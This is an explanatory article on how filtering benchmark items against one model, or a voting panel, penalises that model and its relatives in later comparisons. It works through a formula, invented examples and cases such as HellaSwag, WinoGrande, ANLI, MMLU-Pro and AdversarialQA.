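# How Filtering a Benchmark Against One Model Distorts Later Comparisons

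## What it means to filter a benchmark against a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with accepted answers, used to compare AI models. Filtering a benchmark against a model means running that model on a larger pool of candidate questions and releasing only the ones it gets wrong. Researchers have built language-model benchmarks this way, with variations, since about 2018. The released questions are harder than the full pool, as intended. But scores on them depend on which model was used as the filter as well as on the ability of the model being tested, so equally capable models can get very different scores.

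### Terms

An item is a benchmark question and its accepted answer, and a model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. A model that guesses at random still gets some multiple-choice items right, and its expected accuracy is called the guessing floor. This floor is 25% with four options, 10% with ten, and close to zero when the model has to write out the answer.

The full pool is all the candidate items before the builder removes any. The kept set is what remains and is released as the benchmark. The filter model is the model whose failures decide which items stay. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) call it the "adversary" in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, and other papers call it the "target model". In a panel filter, several models vote on each item.

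A filter can penalise models related to a filter model as well as the filter model itself. For this reason, Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, sorts models into lines. A model line is a group of models that share a developer's base model or series, such as Meta's Llama 2 and the many models that other people trained from it.

### Why builders filter

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest that seems reachable. Of the 60 language benchmarks it examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. The usual example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, on which leading models scored above 90% by January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave those scores as the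 reason for building a new expert-written test, which rejected questions that current models could answer. The models tested at release scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, and the paper says these low scores are "partially by design".

Some advice on benchmark design makes filtering hard to avoid. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that a new benchmark start with the best current models at 0.1% to 10% accuracy. To meet that target, a builder has to find questions those models fail, and the easiest way is to test candidate questions on them. Phang and colleagues, in the 2022 version of their abstract, say this method is attractive because it avoids "the more serious challenge of building more precise benchmarks by conventional means".

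The idea behind filtering is sound, though. Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on 1,000 items, and both solve the same 900. Those 900 items don't help separate the models. On the remaining 100, the scores are 50% and 30%. The leader is still 20 items ahead, but the gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 20.

A recent case comes close to this harmless kind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scores them on a hard subset of CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. It dropped the 30 problems that seven leading models had all solved in five attempts out of five. On the other 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both also solve the dropped 30, those figures correspond to about 84% and 78% on all 70 problems, so the filter nearly doubled the visible gap without favouring either. (A model that fails some of the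 dropped problems gets a small present, since its failures there no longer count.)

The trouble starts when an item leaves because one particular model solved it, whatever the others did.

### The formula

Suppose a builder runs model A once on the full pool, records its answers, and keeps exactly the items that A got wrong. Someone then tests model B on the kept set. B's score there is its accuracy on the items that A failed:

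P(B right | A wrong) = 1 − P(both wrong) / P(A wrong)

P(A wrong) is the fraction of the full pool that A fails, and P(both wrong) is the fraction that both A and B fail. B's accuracy on the full pool does not appear directly, and matters only because it limits how many items both models can fail.

Take a full pool of 1,000 items on which A and B each score 70%. Each fails 300 items, and they fail 200 of them together. That fixes the rest:

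| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Filtering against A keeps the bottom row. On those 300 items A's recorded answers score 0%, by construction, and B scores 100 out of 300, or 33%. The formula gives the same: 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 0.33. Filtering against B keeps the right-hand column instead, and now B scores 0% and A scores 33%. Nothing about either model has changed. A reader who saw only the first benchmark would conclude that B is much the better model, and a reader who saw only the second would conclude the opposite. (The zero belongs to the recorded answers. A model that answers the same items again usually gets a few right, because its output varies from run to run.)

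The difference between A's and B's scores on the full pool depends only on the items that exactly one of them solves. In the table, A alone solves 100 items and B alone solves 100, so they tie. Filtering against A keeps every item that only B solves and removes every item that only A solves. This would happen even if A were much stronger. If A scored 90% on the full pool and B scored 70%, A's recorded answers would still score 0% on the kept set, and B could not score lower.

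How far B's score falls depends on its shared errors with A, meaning how many more items both models fail than their accuracies alone would predict. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail 9% of the pool (0.3 × 0.3), or 90 items. B would then solve 210 of the 300 kept items and score 70%, the same as on the full pool. If B failed exactly the items A failed, it would score 0%, as A does. In the example, B scores 33% because both models fail 200 items, compared with the 90 expected by chance.

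The failures of real systems are usually far from unrelated. In *Classifier Combination for Improved Lexical Disambiguation*, Brill and Wu (1998) measured how often program B is right when program A is wrong, to see whether combining programs would help. They called this the complementary rate and computed it as one minus the fraction of A's errors that the two programs had in common. Their programs labeled each word of a text as a noun, verb and so on. The two best were both close to 97% accurate, with 8,400 and 8,980 errors on about 265,000 words. When the better program was wrong, the other was right 37.7% of the time, and when the other was wrong, the better program was right 41.7% of the time.

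Those two percentages are the scores that a filtered benchmark would have shown. On a test set made of the better program's mistakes, that program would have scored 0% and the slightly weaker one 37.7%. The percentages also imply that the programs shared roughly 5,230 errors, whereas unrelated errors at the same rates would have overlapped fewer than 300 times. Much of that overlap must come from words that are hard for any program, and some from the programs' use of very similar features of the text, which Brill and Wu point out. Neither the formula nor a score on a kept set can be used to separate these two sources.

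### Which comparisons are at risk

We can add three more invented models to the example, still using the 300 items that A failed. C comes from a different developer and is as good as A and B. D is a larger model from A's line, and E is a smaller model from elsewhere.

| Model | Score on full pool | Failures shared with A | Score on kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (filter model) | 70% | 300 | 0% |
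| B | 70% | 200 | 33% |
| C (another developer) | 70% | 150 | 50% |
| D (larger, A's line) | 80% | 180 | 40% |
| E (smaller, another developer) | 60% | 165 | 45% |

Filtering most obviously distorts comparisons between the filter model, A, and the other models, because A cannot win them however good it is. Phang and colleagues filtered four test sets against each of 18 models in turn. Models fine-tuned from the same base as the filter model typically dropped several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. Their method judged items by the filter model's internal representations instead of its recorded answers, so the penalty does not depend on the exact procedure described above.

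The distortion is harder to notice in comparisons between model families, because it can occur even if neither model was used for filtering. B and C score the same on the full pool but 17 points apart on the kept set, only because B's mistakes resemble A's. Someone who didn't know which model was used for filtering would have no reason to doubt that gap.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between small and large models. D is the best model in the table by 10 points, yet it scores below both C and E after filtering. A chart of only D and E would make the larger model appear worse, and people have drawn broad conclusions from charts like that. The numbers here are invented, but Phang and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect in their experiments. On three of the four test sets, the weakest models did slightly better as the filter model grew stronger, while scores in general fell.

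### Leakage and plain difficulty

Two other things can move scores on a hard benchmark, and both are easy to confuse with selection by a filter model.

Filtering differs from test-set leakage, in which benchmark items or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. Leakage raises the score of the model that saw the items, whereas filtering lowers the scores of the filter model and of models that fail on the same items, even if no model has ever seen an item. Keeping a benchmark private protects only against leakage. The CritPt v2 subset is private, but that doesn't affect which problems Artificial Analysis removed from it. Leakage can also affect the filtering itself. If the filter model saw part of the full pool in training, it will tend to answer those items correctly, and the filter will remove them. The remaining set then leans towards items that the filter model has not seen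 but other models may have.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gives a case where leakage looks unlikely. He took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the answer options. He removed every item that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of eight shuffled orders, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20% on these with the question still hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 52% under the same conditions, and tests found no evidence that recall of the public question bank explained its score. Most of the other models he tried stayed near chance after he corrected for their bias towards certain answer positions, so greater ability accounts for a good part of GPT-5.6's score. Even so, the remaining items were "clean"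 only in the sense that Haiku could not reliably answer them from the options alone.

Filtering makes a benchmark harder and also selects questions based on one model's answers, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Harder questions lower nearly every model's score, which is not in itself a distortion. But they can also change the ranking, because luck decides much of the order among models that score near chance. Researchers can separate the effects by building other subsets that are equally hard but chosen without using the filter model's answers, then checking whether the ranking changes as much on those.

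Li did this for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU whose builders removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models had answered correctly. He compared 1,191 pairs of models with no tie to the panel, using all the original MMLU questions and then only those that survived. In 113 pairs, the model that was ahead on the full set was behind on the surviving questions. Random subsets of the same size swapped only 6 to 19 pairs. Subsets matched for subject and estimated difficulty swapped 28 to 48, and subsets also matched for which option was correct swapped 46 to 63. Difficulty and answer position together therefore explain about half of the swaps. The excess swaps were among models that scored close to chance. In the 241 pairs where both models scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 3 swapped, the same number as in the matched subsets. Li does not attribute the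 remainder to the panel, because his matched subsets were still slightly easier than the real one and MMLU-Pro's builders had also removed questions in a later review.

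## Finding out how a benchmark was filtered

MMLU-Pro's release does not show whether the panel or the later review removed a given question, and Li notes that benchmarks rarely report such details. To judge whether a comparison is reliable, a reader usually has to read the paper that introduced the benchmark and work out how the builders filtered it. Procedures called "adversarial" differ a good deal, and so do their effects on the filter model, which scored 0% on one of the benchmarks below and came first on another.

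### Replacing wrong answers: SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives the start of a scene, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and four possible endings. One ending comes from the video's real caption, and a language model wrote the other three. Machine-written text has its own style, so a program might find the right answer just by spotting the ending a person wrote. Zellers and colleagues invented adversarial filtering to prevent this.

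For every scene they had an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, write 1,023 candidate endings. They gave each scene nine of these as its current wrong endings and then ran a loop:

1. Split the scenes at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the test part, find the wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Swap two of them per scene for unused candidates that it rates higher.
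4. Start again with a new random split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features. One used the length of an ending and how predictable it was under a language model, another averaged word meanings without regard to order, a third used short runs of words, and the last used the 100 most common words, with a part-of-speech tag in place of every other word. During filtering, their joint accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that were as good as the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored under 60%.

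That lead did not last, because BERT, a much stronger language model that Google released later in 2018, soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to the LSTM. When the team reran the loop on the LSTM's endings with BERT-Large (the bigger of two BERT models) as the classifier, accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because the LSTM's writing was too easy to recognise. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, accuracy dropped below 30%. The team therefore built HellaSwag with wrong endings from GPT and BERT-Large as the classifier. In every round they reset BERT-Large and fine-tuned it again (trained it further on examples of the task). They also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles.

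BERT-Large came first on the test set with 47.3%, ahead of GPT with 41.7%, even though the questions had been filtered against it (people scored 95.6%). Zellers and colleagues called this surprising, but the procedure partly explains it. The loop replaced wrong endings and never removed a question because BERT-Large had solved it. They also scored a fresh copy of BERT-Large, which they had trained on the finished questions.

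Human review then undid part of the filtering. Workers saw the real ending beside five wrong ones, and the team replaced wrong endings that the workers found realistic. On the video questions, BERT-Large scored 25.5% before this review and 51.7% on the released version, while people scored 60% before and 94% after.

BERT-Large may still have had a handicap, since it was the strongest model in the comparison and its strength could have hidden the effect. The team also tried weaker filters on the WikiHow questions, without human review. BERT-Large scored 63% when the smaller BERT-Base was the filter, compared with about 41% when BERT-Large was the filter. Some of that roughly 22-point gap must come from the stronger filter making the questions harder for every model, but the experiment does not measure how much.

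### Removing items: WinoGrande and AFLite

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) removed whole items instead of rewriting them. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the blank stands for the one who had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 items, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers.

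The team used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, and then discarded them. With the fine-tuned model they turned every other item into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the item inside the model. AFLite, the filtering algorithm, works only on these numbers. RoBERTa itself never answers a question. The loop runs as follows:

1. Pick 10,000 of the remaining items at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings to predict the right option. (A linear classifier just takes a weighted sum of the numbers.)
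2. Have it predict the answers to all the items it did not train on.
3. Repeat these two steps until there are 64 classifiers, each with its own random pick.
4. Give each item a score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
6. Begin again with what is left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 items or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

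The loop left 12,282 items and, at 500 per round, must have taken more than 60 rounds. In the first round, each item's score is based on about 50 predictions. Near the end, it is based on only about a dozen, because each classifier trains on 10,000 of the remaining 12,000 or so items. With two options per item, a few lucky guesses can then push an item over the threshold, so the last removals are partly due to chance.

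Some of the removed items show what AFLite was detecting. In one, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting. A program can link "them" to the balls by matching two positive words, "exciting" and "loved", without understanding the sentence.

AFLite keeps an item if simple classifiers could not predict its answer from RoBERTa's embeddings, which is a weaker condition than RoBERTa getting the item wrong. The best results in the paper, including RoBERTa's, ranged from 59.4% to 79.1% depending on the amount of training data, compared with 94% for people. So we shouldn't expect RoBERTa to score near zero on WinoGrande, and the formula in the previous section does not apply directly to WinoGrande because it assumes filtering on recorded wrong answers.

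WinoGrande was filtered in 2019 and is still used to test newer models. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists WinoGrande scores for Llama 2, Gemma 2 and GPT-4, among others, and notes that researchers often report scores on the 1,267-item validation set because the test answers are not public. The validation set was filtered too, since Sakaguchi and colleagues ran AFLite before they split the data.

### People writing against a model: ANLI

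In the benchmarks described so far, the candidate items existed before the filter ran. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) instead had people write items while a model answered them. The task, natural language inference (NLI), is to read a short passage and decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

A worker received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. Workers had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model misclassified a statement, two other people checked the label and a third settled disagreements. The test sets, with 1,000 items each for the first two rounds and 1,200 for the third, contain only statements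 that the model misclassified and that passed this check.

Round 1 used BERT-Large as the filter model. For round 2, the team trained several copies of RoBERTa, differing only in random seed, and picked one at random each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 used a wider range of passages and stronger RoBERTa copies that had also trained on the round 2 data. Phang and colleagues identify the models in rounds 2 and 3 as RoBERTa-Large.

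BERT-Large, the round 1 filter, got the whole round 1 test set wrong, which Nie and colleagues note is "by design". The RoBERTa filters scored 19.3% on the round 2 test set and 20.4% on round 3, well below the 33% expected from guessing. They scored above zero because only the copy that happened to be answering had to get an item wrong. BERT models with similar training, though without one dataset that RoBERTa had, scored 32.6% and 33.4% on the same two sets. On MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, RoBERTa did better than BERT, scoring about 91% to BERT's roughly 86%.

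Nie and colleagues noted this reversal themselves. They wrote that the writers had found examples RoBERTa "generally struggles with" and that BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, "all have different weaknesses". These remarks imply that rounds 2 and 3 should not be used to rank RoBERTa, although they did not say so directly.

Model-in-the-loop collection, as researchers call this method, has another consequence for anyone who wants to correct a score later. The writers adjusted their statements to the model's reactions, so there is no full pool that existed independently of the filter. ANLI's training set does include statements that the model judged correctly, but nobody verified their labels. Someone who wanted to know what a different filter model would have kept would have to hire writers and start over. (The builders of AdversarialQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, did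 collect separate versions against three different models.)

### Letting a panel vote: MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) ran eight small models with downloadable weights on the original four-option MMLU questions and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. The models were Llama 2 7B and 13B, the chat versions of both, Yi-6B and its chat version, Mistral-7B, and Gemma-7B.

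This panel's make-up matters as much as its size. If all four Llama 2 models failed a question, it stayed in the benchmark, even if every other model on the panel solved it. No other model family had enough votes to keep a question on its own. Related models tend to make the same errors, so the rule probably kept many questions that are hard for Llama 2 in particular.

GPT-4-Turbo then wrote six more wrong options for each surviving question, and experts checked the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged options marked wrong that might be right, and experts reviewed those too. The team also added questions from three other sources without filtering them through the panel. Li matched texts and found 6,580 original MMLU questions in the release, so up to 45% of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items never went through the filter. The share may be lower because his matching misses MMLU questions whose wording changed.

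Wang and colleagues considered whether GPT-4-Turbo might benefit from having written the extra options, and report that it gained no additional advantage. They were less careful about the panel of models that voted in the filtering. Their main results table lists two of these, Gemma-7B (33.7%) and Mistral-7B (30.9%), alongside models that had no vote, without marking which models voted.

BigCodeBench-Hard is a subset of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks that automated tests grade as passed or failed. According to Li, the builders kept tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved and applied some other criteria, which left 148 tasks. The rule is similar to MMLU-Pro's except in how it handles ties. If exactly four of eight models solve an item, MMLU-Pro's rule keeps it and BigCodeBench-Hard's removes it.

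### Newer benchmarks

Some recent benchmark builders name the filter model prominently. OpenAI's SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) states in its abstract that SimpleQA is "adversarially collected against GPT-4 responses". Anyone comparing an OpenAI model with a competitor on SimpleQA can therefore see from the abstract that the questions were filtered against an OpenAI model.

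The notice that a benchmark was filtered against a particular model is easily lost when someone builds a new benchmark from it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from Google, selects 1,000 prompts from SimpleQA and fixes faults such as wrong labels and duplicate questions. Its headline result is that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.6, ahead of other leading models including GPT-5. The abstract describes the paper's own filtering steps (removing duplicates, balancing topics and reconciling sources) but does not mention GPT-4. Yet the SimpleQA questions had already been filtered against GPT-4, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5. GPT-5 may no longer share many of GPT-4's errors, in which case the effect is small, but someone who read only the later abstract would not know to check.

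Other abstracts don't make clear whether the benchmark was filtered against a particular model. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced every task in an older reasoning benchmark with a much harder one of the same type. The best general-purpose model averaged 9.8%, and the best model specialised in reasoning averaged 44.8%. If the builders had raised the difficulty until a general-purpose model failed, that choice alone would have widened the gap. The abstract doesn't say which models they used to judge difficulty, so this is worth checking before quoting the gap.

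*ProactiveBench* (2026) tests whether multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which handle both images and text, are "proactive". It used 22 models from 10 families to filter out items that did not call for this, so that the filtering would not depend on any one model. The broad panel is a real improvement because each model has only a small influence on which items are kept. However, the paper is mistaken in arguing that the filtering "will not impact future MLLMs" because all of them will face the same data. In the previous section's invented example, B and C were equally good and faced the same kept set, yet scored 17 points apart. *ProactiveBench* also reports scores on the unfiltered items, which helps more because readers can check whether the models' order changes.

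A case from October 2026 shows how much one missing detail can matter. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has 642 programming tasks, and its builders chose 51 of them as a "Hard" split based on model failures and expert audits. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solves 30. That 16-task gap is 2.5 percentage points on the whole benchmark and 31 points on Hard.

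If the builders used neither model's failures to select tasks, Hard has simply magnified a real difference. But if they used Gemini's failures and not Astra's, they moved tasks that Gemini fails into Hard, which would lower Gemini's score there and also help produce the tie on the rest. The passage that introduces the split mentions only "model failures" and refers to an appendix for the selection. That appendix is worth reading before citing the 31 points.

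### What to record before trusting a comparison

The first step is to identify the filter model, including its exact version and model family. It also helps to list any models that wrote part of the items, such as GPT for HellaSwag, because a model may rate its own text as more plausible than other models do. If the benchmark draws on an older one, the older benchmark's filter model belongs on the list too. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model to measure how hard a filtered dataset is, and readers can follow that advice only if they know which model it was.

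The next thing to find out is how many answers the builders sampled per item, which has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a filter model always solves 600 of 1,000 items, never solves 200, and solves the remaining 200 half of the time. A builder who samples one answer per item and keeps the failures will have about 300 items, 100 of which the model failed by bad luck. If the model answers these 300 again, it will solve about 50 of them and score 17%. If the builder had instead sampled four answers and kept only the items where all four were wrong, the model would score about 3% on the second attempt. If the builder had kept items where at least one of the four was wrong, it would score 24%. All three benchmarks could be described as "questions that the model gets wrong".

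The example also shows why the threshold has to be recorded, along with how ties are handled. For a panel, the record should also include the number of votes each line had.

Later human review can weaken a filter, as it did for HellaSwag, or hide its effect, as it did for MMLU-Pro. It helps to know whether people checked the items before or after the filter ran, and whether they removed items or only corrected them.

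The size of the handicap in a model's overall score depends on what share of the benchmark's items went through the filter. If a model loses 4 points on the filtered 55% of a benchmark and nothing on the rest, it loses 2.2 points overall. When the release labels the two parts, a reader can also score them separately and see whether the filter model falls behind only on the filtered part.

Finally, it helps to check whether the answers used as votes in filtering are also the answers scored. Li proves that when they are, a panel member's own vote can never raise its score on the kept set, whatever the panel, threshold or items. There is no such guarantee for new answers from the same model, and the effect is usually smaller. In his experiments on BigCodeBench, the penalty was about a third as large for models that answered a differently worded version of the tasks. Retraining the model can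 change its score even more. BERT scored 0% on round 1 of ANLI as the filter model, and 44.2% after Nie and colleagues trained it on that round's training data.

The table applies these headings to the benchmarks whose construction this section describes. A dash marks a point to look up in the benchmark's own release.

| Benchmark | Filter model and line | Answers per item | What stays | Later human review | Unfiltered share | Are the voting answers scored? |
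|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Four small style classifiers | One per round | Wrong endings that fool the classifiers | Yes | None | No |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large (BERT line); GPT wrote the endings | One per round | Wrong endings that fool BERT-Large | Yes, several rounds | None | No, BERT-Large was trained afresh |
| WinoGrande | Linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings | Up to 64 predictions per round | Items with under 75% correct predictions | No, only before the filter | None | No |
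| ANLI, round 1 | BERT-Large (BERT line) | One | Items the model misjudged | Yes, two or three people | None in the test set | Yes, for the original BERT-Large |
| ANLI, rounds 2 and 3 | Copies of RoBERTa-Large (RoBERTa line) | One, from a random copy | Items that copy misjudged | Yes, two or three people | None in the test set | In part, since one copy answered each item |
| MMLU-Pro | Eight models: Llama 2 (four), Yi (two), Mistral, Gemma | One per model | Items that at most four solved | Yes | Up to 45% | No, most items gained options after the vote |
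| BigCodeBench-Hard | A panel of models | – | Tasks that fewer than half solved, subject to other criteria | – | None | – |

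## Estimating the handicap of the model that did the filtering

The filter model's handicap is most naturally measured as its shortfall against a model that does equally well on the full pool but had no part in the filtering. BERT scored 0% on round 1 of ANLI with the answers that selected the items, and 44.2% after further training, but neither score measures its handicap without that comparison. To estimate the handicap, we need scores on the kept set for the filter model's recorded answers, fresh answers from the same model, and the outside model's answers.

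### Three scores on one kept set

A hypothetical full pool has 1,000 items that require written answers, so guessing earns no credit. The filter model solves each of the 500 easier items 90% of the time and each of the 500 harder items 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. The builder runs the model once and keeps the roughly 400 items it fails, about 50 easier and 350 harder.

| Answers scored on the 400 kept items | Correct | Score |
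|---|---|---|
| Filter model, recorded answers | 0 | 0% |
| Filter model, fresh answers | 45 + 105 = 150 | 37.5% |
| Outside model, also 60% on the full pool, unrelated errors | 240 | 60% |

The first gap, from 0% to 37.5%, exists because the filter model fails many items only some of the time. The second gap, 22.5 points, is a real handicap, because items that are harder for this model in particular make up half of the full pool but seven-eighths of the kept set.

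The second gap depends on how much the outside model's errors overlap with the filter model's. An outside model that had the same 500 hard items and the same error rates would also score 37.5%, so an estimate of the handicap means little without the name of the comparison model.

### Regression to the mean

The filter model's score rose on its second attempt because of regression to the mean, not because the model improved. A group picked for an extreme result on one noisy measurement will usually look less extreme on the next. The same thing happens in reverse to the 600 items that the builder removed. The filter model solved all of them the first time, but on a second attempt it would solve only about 450, or 75%. With the 150 it now solves in the kept set, the total is again 600 out of 1,000.

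There is an exact expression for the fresh score. Write p for the chance that the filter model solves a given item. After one recorded failure per item,

expected fresh score = mean(p) − variance(p) / (1 − mean(p))

In the example, every p is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.6, so the variance is 0.09 and the fresh score is 0.6 − 0.09/0.4 = 0.375. If the model had a 60% chance on every item, the variance would be zero and the kept set would be a random sample. Fresh answers would then score 60%, even though the recorded answers still scored 0%. At the other extreme, a model that always solves the same 600 items and never solves the rest has a variance of 0.24 and a fresh score of 0%.

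For an outside model with chance q of answering each item correctly, the expected score is mean(q) − covariance(p, q) / (1 − mean(p)). The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same items, and zero when their errors are unrelated.

A benchmark builder can estimate the handicap without knowing p by running the filter model twice over the full pool and using the second run in place of model B in the formula from the first section. In this example, the model fails 400 items on the first run and about 250 of those again on the second, so the formula gives 1 − 250/400 = 37.5%.

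Filtering can make a new model look like an improvement when it isn't. Suppose a developer's model scores 0% on a new benchmark because it was the filter, and the next version scores 35%. In this example, the old version would score slightly above 35% if it answered the questions again. Any claim of improvement over a filter model should use the old model's score from a new run as the baseline.

### Requiring several failures

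Keeping only the items that the filter model fails on every one of several runs removes most of this luck, as the earlier example with four answers per item showed. In the present pool, it gives:

| Failures required | Items kept | Easier items among them | Filter model, fresh answers | Outside model, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 2 | 250 | 5 | 31.2% | 60% |
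| 3 | 172 | 0 or 1 | 30.2% | 60% |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 30.0% | 60% |

By the third run, almost none of the unlucky easy items remain. The fresh score levels off at 30% because the model still solves the harder items at that rate, though it would keep falling if the pool included items the model never solves. The handicap against the outside model, however, grows from 22.5 points to 30. A stricter filter therefore identifies more accurately what the filter model cannot do, but makes the benchmark less suitable for comparing that model with others.

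In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a very strict rule of this kind to build ImageNet-A, a set of photographs. They dropped a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 image classifiers recognised the object in any of ten crops. A new ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal photographs of the same 200 kinds of object. So very little of the original failure was luck. The failure was also hard to remove by training, since a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%.

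DenseNet-121, which has a different design and had no part in the filtering, also scored around 2% on ImageNet-A, so ResNet-50's handicap relative to it is roughly zero. ImageNet-A was hard for many image classifiers of that generation. The retrained ResNet-50's score of 2.17% shouldn't be read as its handicap, because a low score alone can't show whether the items are hard in general or hard for that model.

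### Retraining with new random seeds

Classifiers such as BERT normally give the same answer every time, so running one again would reproduce the zero. Chance enters during training, which starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so researchers have to retrain the model to get fresh answers.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, estimated this handicap for AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension set they collected separately against three filter models: BiDAF, an older kind of network and the weakest of the three, BERT-Large, and RoBERTa-Large. Workers saw a passage and wrote questions about it until the model's answer overlapped too little with their own. This produced a test set for each model of 1,000 questions it had failed. The team then trained ten new copies of each model on the original training data, a reading-comprehension set called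 SQuAD, changing only the random seed.

| Questions written against | Original model | New copies, average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0% | 11.6% |
| BERT-Large | 0% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0% | 16.1% |

These are exact-match scores, which count an answer only if it matches the accepted one word for word. The copies differed by only about a point, so nearly any retraining would have answered a similar number of questions correctly. The averages were much the same on a second set of 1,000 questions per model (10.7%, 19.7% and 15.7%). On somewhere between a ninth and a fifth of the questions, one particular training run had failed but other copies of the same model could succeed.

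The paper also has the material for the third score. BERT and RoBERTa are about equally good on ordinary SQuAD questions when each question has one accepted answer, at 74.8% and 73.2%. (Under SQuAD's usual, more lenient scoring, the RoBERTa used in the collection was about 4 points ahead of the BERT.) A second experiment tested copies of both, again trained only on SQuAD, on all three sets:

| Questions written against | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
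|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 46.4% | 48.9% | 2.5 points |
| BERT-Large | 24.4% | 31.3% | 6.9 points |
| RoBERTa-Large | 17.3% | 16.1% | −1.2 points |

The first row can serve as a baseline because neither model was the filter for the BiDAF questions. Relative to that baseline, BERT loses about 4.4 points to RoBERTa on the questions filtered against BERT, and RoBERTa loses about 3.7 points to BERT on those filtered against RoBERTa. These losses are much smaller than the zeros suggest, but the estimate is rough. BERT's 24.4% doesn't match the 18.9% from the first experiment, although the figures for the other two models agree, and using 18.9% would raise BERT's handicap to nearly 10 points. RoBERTa is also a retrained version of BERT, and a less similar model might have done better than RoBERTa on BERT's questions, or better than BERT on RoBERTa's.

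Some of the handicap seems to remain after extra training. Bartolo and colleagues trained both models on SQuAD plus the training questions from all three collections. RoBERTa still scored higher than BERT on the questions filtered against BERT (55.1% to 52.1%), and BERT still scored higher on those filtered against RoBERTa (43.0% to 41.6%). These results led them to suggest that each class of model may have its own weaknesses. The second gap is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

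### Scoring worse than guessing

The same result is most striking in ANLI. The RoBERTa models used as filters scored about 20% on rounds 2 and 3, where random guessing would score 33%, and RoBERTa models that the writers had never tried to fool also did badly. Nie and colleagues trained one on only SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary inference datasets, and it scored 25.4% on round 2 and 22.1% on round 3. A BERT model with the same training scored 28.9% and 28.8%, although it scored about 4 points lower on MNLI. Phang and colleagues later fine-tuned their own RoBERTa-Large on the same two datasets and found it "markedly below chance" on both rounds, while most of the other models they tried scored close to chance.

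A retrained copy of RoBERTa scored below chance. If the writers had only exploited random errors in individual copies, its accuracy should have recovered towards its usual level. To score below chance, a model has to choose particular wrong labels more often than guessing would, and different RoBERTa copies evidently chose many of the same ones. Using several copies during collection reduced the influence of any single training run, but it did not reduce the disadvantage to RoBERTa models as a group.

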